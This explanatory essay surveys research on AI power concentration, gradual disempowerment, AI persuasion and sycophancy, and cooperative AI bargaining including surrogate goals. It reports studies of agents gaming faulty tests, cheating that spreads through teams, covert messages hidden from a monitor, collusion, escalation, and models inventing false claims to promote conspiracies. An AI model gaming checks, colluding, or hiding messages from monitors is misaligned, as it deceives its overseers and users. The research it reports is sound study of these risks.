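Some companies have tried to limit the power of their owners. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. Under a structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the board of the company's commercial arm. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. Independent boards can resist investors who put profit above everything else, but they are weaker against executives who use the company's best AI in secret. To stop that, a board would need its own technical staff, records of how executives use the systems, and employees willing to carry out its decisions.

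In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that people high in traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism have caused immense harm as rulers, and that advanced technology could let them cause more. They recommend research on hard-to-fake tests for these traits, so that voters and institutions can keep such people out of power.

Screening out malevolent candidates for powerful posts would be hard to do fairly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 16 malevolent people and 49 others, so three-quarters of those it flags are innocent. A ruling party could also use such a test to disqualify its opponents. A positive result might be more useful as a reason to investigate someone's past conduct than as a bar to office. Limits on what any one person can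 do with AI would still be necessary, because screening will miss some people and power changes others.

### How widely should access spread?

Sharing the strongest AI makes it harder for anyone to dominate, but each new holder could misuse it. Suppose each holder has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, perhaps by helping terrorists make a pathogen. The annual risk is about 3% with three holders and 63% with a hundred. The first few rivals probably provide most of the protection against domination, which is a reason to prefer a handful of developers to publishing the strongest models for anyone to download. An argument for publication is that a handful of companies might collude or obey the same government.

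People can also use a model without owning a copy. A court or an opposition party could use the same AI as the president through an online service that blocks requests for help with weapons. This is the most attractive form of sharing because it spreads dangerous abilities least. But the supplier could cut off its critics, so their access would need legal protection.

The other drawback of spreading power is a faster race, which leaves close rivals less time for safety. A single project could slow down without anyone overtaking it. But Forethought warns that if superintelligent AI came to do almost all the world's work, the project's governing board might gradually become something like a world government. The board would decide whom the AI obeys and settle any question the AI's constitution left unclear.

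Forethought therefore looks for ways to combine a secure lead with divided control. One country could lead while several of its companies share the work, or a coalition of democracies could run the project together. The project could also be fully global, though Forethought considers a version that includes China extremely unlikely in the current political climate. Any of these could start under temporary rules. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

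Countries outside the leading project also have some leverage. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential or nearly essential parts of the chip supply chain, and new factories take a long time to build. Forethought wants democratic allies of the United States to increase this leverage by building more data centres and advanced chip factories, but concedes that this could fuel an arms race. Deals to share power would weaken the motive to race if they were made before anyone had won, but they would also have to cover the solar system's resources.

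### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that current trends and incentives could lead to this even if there is no sudden leap in AI and no hostile system. Governments listen to people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The US federal government, for example, gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes. If AI did most of the work, that money would have to come from whoever owned the AI, and the government would have more reason to please them than to please voters. Companies would also have less need for human workers, and perhaps for human customers.

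Most safeguards against coups would not prevent this. Auditors would find no secret loyalty, and an AI trained to refuse illegal orders would never receive any. Competition between developers might even speed up the process, since a company that kept people in charge could lose business to one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues call for research to track the problem, international coordination, regulation and ways to strengthen human influence. These proposals are much vaguer than the remedies for coups. Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds could keep people fed, but people would still depend on the government's goodwill.

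*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. A society whose institutions were failing might stop building data centres, or voters might rebel while they still had some power. Voters could also require human control in advance, but they would have to act while replacing each person with AI still looked like an improvement.

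In November 2026, AI leaders argued about whether people should willingly give up some of this control. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should, in many cases, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it is irrational to keep people at the wheel once AI is demonstrably safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

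Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro distinguishes whether machines should govern people from how much work they should do on their own. The distinction is clear for a self-driving car, because passengers can get out and a city can ban it. Mills recalls a 2024 essay in which Amodei suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and there the distinction is less clear.

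Gradual disempowerment could happen entirely through handing over tasks, without any single decision to let AI govern. It is therefore useful to ask of each task whether people could take it back, and how hard that would be. A hospital that lets AI read its scans can return the job to radiologists as long as it still employs some. If a government lets AI write its budgets for twenty years, it may have no officials left who can judge them.

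## Can AI help people reason and decide better?

People can take a task back from AI only if they notice that AI is doing it badly. That takes good information and sound judgement, and AI could improve or damage both. Work on "AI for epistemics" aims to bring about the improvements before the damage. Finnveden makes the case for this work in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He expects most of the risk of AI takeover to come from avoidable mistakes, because hardly anyone powerful wants a takeover. He writes that his estimate of the risk would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about it.

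Early work could have lasting effects, because people who reason well are better at recognising which tools help them reason. Poor reasoning can also reinforce itself, as in Forethought's example of cults that make members cut off friends and relatives who question the group. AI may strengthen this feedback, since developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. The effects may be less dramatic than this suggests, because people have adapted to new kinds of propaganda before. Forethought replies that AI could change what people read much faster than they can adapt.

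### Making dishonesty more expensive

Some proposed tools, such as an assistant that briefs a minister before a meeting, help one person at a time. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) expects more from public tools, which would change what people choose to say. One example is a reliability tracker. AI would collect a public figure's past statements and pick out the factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check each against sources or later events and publish a rating with the reasoning behind it.

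Suppose a pundit gains 10 units of attention from a false claim and loses 50 if her audience finds out. If the chance of exposure is 10%, she gains 5 on average. If a tracker raises that chance to 30%, she loses 5 on average and has a reason to stop, even if most of her audience never opens the tracker. But if her audience hardly minds and she loses only 5 when exposed, she still gains from the claim even when exposure is certain. Forethought describes societies as settling into either a high-honesty or a low-honesty pattern, and a tracker would probably do much more to keep a society in the high-honesty pattern than to move one out of the low-honesty pattern.

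Predictions should be scored in a way that rewards honesty. A common score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A pundit who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she claims to be certain, she expects 0.3 × 1² = 0.3, so she should expect a worse score if she exaggerates. She could still score very well by predicting only the obvious, so Forethought suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. On controversial subjects, Forethought would let users choose which sources to trust, but each political camp might then end up with its own ratings.

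Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, which is cheap if thousands of people read the result. Flagging every manipulative phrase in an hour of someone's reading would cost at least a dollar at late-2025 prices, and perhaps far more. These costs are falling quickly, but lawsuits and attacks from people with bad ratings may be more lasting problems.

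### Persuasion works in both directions

When GPT-4 talked people out of conspiracy theories in the 2024 experiment, it could draw on years of published rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach within days of a shocking event, when there was much less to cite. The researchers recruited 472 Americans who suspected a conspiracy behind the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump, and 1,042 who suspected one behind the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants talked to an AI that tried to change their minds, some read a list of known facts, and some talked to an AI about an unrelated subject.

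On a 100-point scale, belief fell about 7 points more after the debunking conversation than after the unrelated one, and about 6 points more than after the list of facts. Because so little was known about Trump's attacker, the AI relied more on asking questions and urging patience. Evidence of a lasting effect was mixed. Two months later, people who had received the Trump debunking were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. The Kirk debunking had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a church soon afterwards.

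In those experiments, the AI only argued against conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI also argued for them. Across the four, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI instructed either to promote or debunk it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

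| Model | Change in belief when promoting | Change when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Debunking the theories did not reliably change average belief more than promoting them, unless someone designed or instructed the model to favor the truth. (For the last three models, the instructions explicitly allowed invented evidence.) Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims removed about two-thirds of its power to promote the theories but little of its power to debunk them, partly because it sometimes began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote.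 When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that seemed to support it. A fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theories, and participants' belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it. Developers can evidently build in this preference for debunking, but someone who trains their own model can leave it out.

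More encouragingly, debunking made people much less willing to post in support of a conspiracy theory, while promotion made them only slightly more willing, if at all. However, these were mock posts that were never published. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims left people more sceptical than they had been at the start. But they had that conversation straight away, after learning that the AI had misled them, and a propagandist would not offer such a correction.

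Political persuasion follows a similar pattern. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion about 40% more than reading a short persuasive message it had written, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence raised the average effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when the AI was simply told to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

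Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small open model moved opinion by about 9 points instead of about 6, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI may therefore spread beyond a few large companies, although this method still depended on one of them because the second model was a version of GPT-4o.

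### What makes a good adviser?

People will probably form more of their views while asking AI for help than while arguing with it. Developers have a commercial reason to make that help flattering. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the poster's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

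In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical AI. Those who talked to the flattering one were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across all the experiments, people also trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again. Each participant had only a brief exchange, so these results don't show what people would prefer after a year of bad advice.

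Flattery could do more harm when the user runs a company or a country. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company has a new model that the safety team cannot rule out is deceptive. The team wants a pause, but rivals are rumoured to be close behind. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly responded with detailed strategic analysis, and rarely with questions about whether one person should make this decision, whether the rumours were true, or whether the belief that "our safety culture is better" might be self-serving. The study took a couple of days and used the author's own ideal answers as the standard, so it is better evidence of what to test than of how models compare.

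The same note suggests how an adviser could raise ethical concerns without preaching. In another example, a senator's aide wants to know which health bills would pass and please voters. The AI answers, then separately mentions a pandemic bill that could matter enormously, without pretending that it meets either condition. If a user hears an objection and still wants to go ahead, the AI helps, unless the request is harmful. In one sample conversation, the AI argues for giving a company's alignment team more computing power, then helps an executive explain a small allocation honestly.

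An AI adviser that gives opinions could end up spreading propaganda for its developer. Forethought wants AI to steer users towards the common good only transparently and only on uncontroversial matters, which would exclude abortion, for example. Evaluators could check for bias towards one side by swapping the party or company attached to a proposal and seeing whether the AI's verdict changes, but this would not establish which matters count as uncontroversial.

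MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that competition will determine the character of AI whatever anyone recommends. They reply that a handful of leading companies will have some freedom, that users' early expectations may last, and that some improvements put a company at almost no competitive disadvantage. For example, a company loses few customers over how its AI behaves in a constitutional crisis, because such crises are rare. This reply is good for rare emergencies but weaker for flattery, which users encounter every day and seem to like.

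### Forecasts are easier to check than strategy

Forecasting should be easier for AI to learn than most kinds of judgement, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Finnveden imagines one AI writing questions about tomorrow's newspaper, another forecasting the answers, and a third marking the forecasts once the paper is out. Developers could train models on huge numbers of such questions, and officials could check a model's record before relying on it. Both would be harder with questions that take longer to resolve.

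Decisions about transformative AI often depend on outcomes decades away. One way to practise forecasting is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it what happened next. Finnveden notes that this is surprisingly hard, because websites update old articles with information that reveals the answers. He also suggests using forecasts of the next one to twelve months to study which kinds of argument lead people towards the right answer, and whether an AI that was trying to mislead them could do so unnoticed. The lessons might carry over to longer forecasts, though nobody could check that for years.

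Much of the most important work is on questions that later events won't settle. Macrostrategy, for example, is research on big-picture questions, such as what rights to give digital minds or which new technologies will be most dangerous. Forethought thinks that getting AI to do this well even three to six months earlier than it otherwise would could be "a huge deal". It discusses planning for a hundredfold increase in research output. At that rate, six months would yield as much research as the field now produces in 50 years, possibly before governments had made their most important decisions. This assumes that the quality holds up and that people read the results.

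To get there, Forethought proposes collecting examples of good reasoning, building benchmarks, and developing software that lets AI researchers build on each other's work. It also proposes training people to manage those researchers, and reserving computing power. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues have started with a set of conceptual arguments that thoughtful people have rated. Forethought guesses that training AI would need dozens of times more ratings. Philosophy graduate students could supply some of them.

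Forethought thinks that AI's judgement in philosophy and strategy already lags behind skills that are easier to train, and expects this to continue. Correct answers are hard to obtain, and the text that models learn from contains few examples of excellent strategic thinking. Few people judge such work well, so human ratings may be unreliable. Small benchmarks would add to the problem. If a test asked an AI to pick the better argument in each of 50 pairs, an AI that guessed at random would score at least 60% about one time in ten, but with 500 pairs it would almost never do so.

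Training an AI on more ratings could also make it more convincing without making it more accurate, because people often can't tell whether an argument clarifies something or merely feels satisfying. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this "epistemic misalignment" and warns that it could lead people to hand the universe over to digital minds that feel nothing. It expresses hope that researchers can find training methods that more plausibly track the truth, but says the solution is unclear.

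### Wiser AI

Chi Nguyen's proposal is about this harder kind of judgement. Nguyen uses "wisdom" to mean careful moral reflection and philosophical caution more than skill at forecasting. The most ambitious approach is to prepare AI to reason well about difficult philosophical questions in general. Developers could include such questions in training, so that AI doesn't first encounter them when the stakes are high. They could also teach AI to recognise when evidence is scarce and an answer rests mainly on intuition, and to leave those questions to people.

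A narrower approach is to improve AI's reasoning on a few topics that seem especially important. One such topic is when to avoid learning something. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $100 and a one-in-ten chance of losing it, and they agree to split whatever is left, which gives both some insurance. If Alice could find out her outcome before signing, she would sign only if she were going to lose her money. Bob, knowing this, would refuse, and both would lose the insurance. People with superhuman advisers might ruin valuable agreements by asking too many questions too soon.

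As a last resort, developers could train AI to hold particular philosophical views. Nguyen thinks this is the easiest of the three approaches and the least valuable. It is also the riskiest if the views are wrong, since an AI that millions of people consult could spread the same mistake to all of them. Improving an AI's reasoning gives it a better chance of noticing errors, including its developers'. But the proposal has the same measurement problem as macrostrategy, because developers need a way to tell a wise answer from one that only sounds wise.

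### Would the market do this anyway?

Companies will pay for accurate forecasts, and they already put enormous effort into making AI more capable in general. Finnveden advises against working on anything that companies will do better or that more computing power will solve by default. That leaves tools that mostly benefit people who don't pay for them. For example, an honest tracker of politicians' reliability would help everyone who hears them speak, but neither the politicians nor most voters would buy it. Forethought suggests selling assessments of corporate statements to investors first, or persuading existing platforms to build the tools in. Something similar already works on X, where users, and more recently bots, write notes that add context to misleading posts. X shows a note only if people across the political spectrum find it helpful.

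Funders also have to decide what will still be useful when AI can write most software. Forethought expects that anyone with enough computing power will then be able to build powerful tools quickly. Data from human experts will still take time to collect, and a reputation for fairness will take longer to build. Smaller organisations might therefore do more good by testing other people's tools than by building competing ones. Tools for negotiating and verifying agreements face some of the same obstacles.

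Popularity is a poor guide to which AI tools deserve trust. In the first of the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, people's trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading kind. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, that difference reversed. People therefore did not reliably penalise AI for misleading them. A mediocre or biased early tool could become the one everybody relies on and recommend itself over better ones. Heavy use of AI tools might also leave people less able to think critically without them.

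Forethought's main safeguard is to let outsiders inspect how a tool reaches its verdicts and test how it behaves. This would help more with a tool that traces a claim back to its sources than with a persuasive chatbot, because readers can follow the sources themselves. It may also be easier to agree on such rules now than later. Finnveden points out that people who believe they are right expect an impartial method to support them. They may oppose it once they learn that it doesn't.

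## How can AI systems be made to cooperate and bargain well?

People with excellent advice can still harm each other when their interests differ. Suppose Ann and Ben each ask an AI assistant to arrange dinner on a busy Saturday. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that such an assistant could make a reservation at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later, and cancel the rest. The table gives illustrative values for the evening, with Ann's listed first.

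| | Ben's assistant books one table | Ben's assistant books them all |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's assistant books one table | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ann's assistant books them all | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Ann is one unit better off if her assistant books every table, whatever Ben's assistant does, and the same is true for Ben. Two perfectly aligned assistants therefore book every table, and each user gets 2 units when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Making the assistants more loyal or more intelligent would not help, because each has already found the best option for its user. Two governments whose AI strategists each recommend building more drones could be in the same position, with much more at stake.

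*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research on cooperation problems involving AI. It describes alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a person and the AI that works for her, whereas cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems, between parties whose wishes all count. The field covers four capabilities: understanding what others want and can do, communicating with them, making commitments they will believe, and building institutions such as norms and contracts.

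In the restaurant case, it would be enough for Ann's assistant to bind itself to book one table if and only if Ben's does the same. Ben would then get 3 by cooperating and 2 by grabbing every table. An unconditional promise to book one table would fail, because Ben's assistant could still grab every table and get him 4. An institution could also solve the problem, for instance if restaurants shared their lists and cancelled duplicate bookings.

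Dafoe and colleagues thought that AI researchers had paid too much attention to games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. Such games are rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and only rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. They also wanted work on cooperation to start early, because cooperation depends on shared conventions, and poor ones may be hard to replace once many AI systems rely on them.

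### Three ways for groups of AI to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents want the same result but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, where drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

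Conflict here means any failure between agents with different goals that leads to an outcome that could have been better for someone and worse for no one. This includes overfishing as well as war. In a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource only 54% of the time. In war games by Rivera and colleagues, AI agents ran eight nations, and all five models tested showed some form of escalation even when they had peaceful options.

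Agents collude when they cooperate although people want them to compete or monitor each other. After German petrol stations began using algorithms that adapted their prices to local conditions and competitors, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers. Language models can also collude through hidden messages. In one experiment, GPT-4 varied its choice of words to send a secret message undetected by an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, although nobody had trained it to.

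The language models in these experiments are now several generations old. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI gets better at communicating. But they think conflict and collusion could get worse, because agents have reasons to engage in both and greater ability would help them do so.

### How cheating spreads through a team

Developers usually test AI systems one at a time, which can miss problems that appear only in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

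Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work.

In another experiment, cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when the check had already accepted it.

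Vaid thinks agents treat the label as permission. Some evidence for this is that 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, although they had no cheat to copy. But agents could also see in the record a method that worked when honest attempts had failed, which may explain why so many copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected. Both explanations are probably partly right.

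Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and other models may behave differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an older Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The spread of cheating also has limits. In large networks of agents, up to 30% cheated on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

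Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. Marketplaces for AI negotiators may need a similar precaution, because an agent that sees a rival profit from breaking a promise could conclude that the marketplace allows broken promises.

### Why bargains fail

Even agents that follow every rule can miss a deal that would benefit both sides. One common reason is private information. Suppose a company would license a medical dataset for anything above 20, and it thinks a hospital is equally likely to value the data at 100 or 40. If the company asks for just under 100, it sells half the time and expects a profit of about 40. If it asks for just under 40, it always sells but makes only about 20. So it asks for the higher price, and half the time the sale falls through even though the hospital values the data at twice the company's minimum.

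The hospital could explain that the data is worth only 40 to it, but it would have a reason to say so even if the data were worth more. Better reasoning does not remove this incentive, so Hammond and colleagues warn that general progress in AI may not prevent such failures. They cite a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite showing that efficient trade cannot be guaranteed when buyer and seller each have private information about how much they value a good. Wars can start in a similar way, when governments misjudge each other's strength or resolve.

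Forethought proposes AI intermediaries, which might help by examining sensitive information and disclosing only what a deal requires. In the example, an AI inspector could read the hospital's plans and confirm that the data is worth no more than 40 to it. The two sides might then agree on a price of 30, and each would gain 10. For an arms treaty, an inspector could examine a weapons factory and report only whether the country is complying. Hammond and colleagues add that an AI could be designed to erase what it had seen, which a human inspector can't do.

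Both sides would have to believe that the inspector was loyal to neither of them, had seen the real factory, and had erased its memory. Outside audits have done badly at finding planted loyalties, so governments have good reason to be wary. Commercial licences would be a safer place to start, because a mistake would lead to financial loss rather than war.

Verification is also important after the parties sign, because an agreement can collapse if one of them would later do better by breaking it. According to one theory of the First World War, Germany feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not credibly promise not to use that power to expand. AI agents might be able to make such promises credible, because one agent could read another's code, or run a copy of that agent to see what it would do, before agreeing. Theorists have shown that this can help, but Hammond and colleagues say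 it has yet to find practical applications.

Credible commitments can also cause conflict. If two agents each irrevocably demand 65% of a resource before seeing the other's demand, both demands can't be met and neither agent can back down. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were killed or cut off. The system made the threat more believable, but once triggered it would have left little chance to correct a mistake. An agent that negotiates over anything dangerous should therefore be able to make promises, but not to make them irrevocable instantly.

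AI could also find deals that people would overlook. Ten issues with three options each allow 59,049 possible packages, far more than a team of diplomats could discuss. Forethought thinks AI negotiators are most promising when there are too many possible compromises to search by hand, as in this example. Finnveden suggests a more speculative advantage in his project list for Forethought. A negotiator who shows interest in an unfavourable proposal can weaken her position, but if an AI does so, its side can dismiss the remark as an error. This would work only while AI made enough real errors for the excuse to be plausible.

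Training also affects how AI systems bargain. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeated play and self-criticism made language models more aggressive bargainers. They warn that an agent trained against too narrow a range of opponents could be dangerously overconfident when it meets one with different tactics.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Some negotiations will fail however good the tools are, so another approach is to make failure less harmful. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer set out the theory of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off than if they had bargained in their default way. The parties can know that such a change is safe without predicting how the bargaining will go.

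*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a hypothetical friend of Alice and Bob who has a stake in how their game turns out. The friend can't tell how either of two games would end, since each might end in several ways, but she may be able to match the possible results of one game with those of the other and find that both players always do better in the second.

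*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) gives a formal definition. Let Φ match each outcome *a* of the original game *G* with the outcomes *a′* that might replace it in a new game *G′*. Then *G′* is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if

*u*ᵢ(*a′*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*a*)

for every player *i* and every matched pair, and at least one possible outcome is certain to be replaced by a strictly better one. Here *u*ᵢ is the value of an outcome to player *i*.

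The best-known example is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent so that threats will target that goal instead of anything the person cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the following year.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could instruct his AI to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If Bob's AI refuses and she carries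 out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose two sides can threaten each other, there is a 10% chance of conflict, and each side would lose 10 in a conflict. If both adopt surrogate goals, each would lose only 2.

| What would have happened | What happens with surrogate goals | Gain for each side |
|---|---|---|
| The first side gets the better deal | The same | 0 |
| The second side gets the better deal | The same | 0 |
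| Conflict, costing each side 10 | Conflict, costing each side 2 | 8 |

The expected loss from conflict falls from 0.1 × 10 = 1 to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so each side gains 0.8 on average. The two sides don't need to know the 10% chance of conflict in advance or agree on who deserves the better deal. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, considers this the main attraction, because the change makes conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power.

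### Why behaviour has to stay the same

The gain of 0.8 assumes that surrogate goals change only the harm from conflict. But people are tempted to take more risks when conflict is less harmful. Suppose a negotiator is considering a tougher demand that has a 60% chance of winning her an extra 5 and a 40% chance of causing a conflict. If the harm from conflict is 10, the demand is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so she doesn't make it. If the harm is 2, the demand is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, so she does. If both sides reason like this and the chance of conflict rises from 10% to 50%, the expected harm returns to 1, which cancels the gain.

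The AI therefore has to dislike the surrogate harm as much as it would have disliked the real one. It still counts conflict as a loss of 10, even though its owner loses only 2. In the theory, this follows from an assumption in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. In practice, owners know they will lose only 2 and may be tempted to tell their agents to be bolder.

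Alice also has to believe that Bob's AI really cares about burnt money. If it gave in to real threats 40% of the time but to threats of burning money only 10% of the time, she would go back to the adverts. If it gave in to threats of burning money 80% of the time, she would have a reason to threaten Bob more often. If both kinds of threat work equally well, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her one by making his AI slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but if she ignored the surrogate goal anyway, perhaps through incompetence, his AI would respond to a real threat differently from how he originally wanted.

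Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave this consistently. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They sampled each model's response 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

Explaining surrogate goals to the models and asking them to adopt one worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better. The model first decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites the message as an ordinary threat, then responds to that version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The fresh conversation is important because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in. For threats, training a model on examples of the right responses worked about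 as well as the three-step method.

The three-step method had fewer side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained model. Such side effects matter because an AI that cared about burnt money everywhere might waste its owner's resources trying to stop people from burning money for other reasons, such as art.

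The experiments show that the behaviour is technically possible, even with models from 2023 and 2024. But each scenario had an obvious harmless counterpart to the real threat, and the AI could only give in or refuse. Real victims have other options. For example, Bob could answer Alice's adverts with his own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be. A real threat might also draw in a third party who has no stake in the harmless version. The experiments also didn't test whether an opponent would believe that the surrogate goal is real, and convincing them may be the hardest part.

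In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) study renegotiation, a method that does not require a surrogate goal. Each side hands the bargaining to a program that first works out what its default strategy would do. If the two defaults would clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both. Here too, someone who expects a clash to be replaced by a better outcome may be tempted to choose a tougher default. DiGiovanni also worries that AI systems, or the people supervising them, might make earlier commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. This is a reason to study these improvements before negotiators that can make such commitments exist.

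### Cooperating without contact

Everything so far requires the parties to communicate, or at least observe each other. Some decision theorists think that agents who reason alike can cooperate without doing either. Suppose Ann's and Ben's assistants are copies of the same AI. If Ann's books only one table, Ben's probably will too. Let *q* be the chance that they make the same choice. Using the payoffs in the first table, booking one table is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to Ann, and booking every table is worth 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Booking one table is worth more when *q* is above 0.75.

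This argument relies on evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for. Causal decision theory, its main rival, judges an action only by what it would cause. Ann's assistant cannot affect what Ben's does, so on the causal view it should book every table even if its copy is certain to do the same. Philosophers have argued for decades about which theory is right without settling it.

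Evidential cooperation in large worlds extends the argument to agents who will never meet. If the universe is big enough, it probably contains a great many agents who reason much as we do but have different values. Suppose each can give up 1 unit of value by its own standards to create 3 units by another's. If someone here makes that sacrifice, it is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, including some whose sacrifices benefit her values. So she should expect a net gain of 2 units, although she will never see it.

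A few writers rank this idea highly because it could change what a whole civilisation should do with its resources. Most of the agents who reason like us might be far away, and the idea may give us a reason to take their values into account. Forethought gives acausal trade, a closely related idea, as an example of an insight people may need to reach a great future. Finnveden thinks an AI's decision theory could affect how cooperative it is, even if people have lost control of it.

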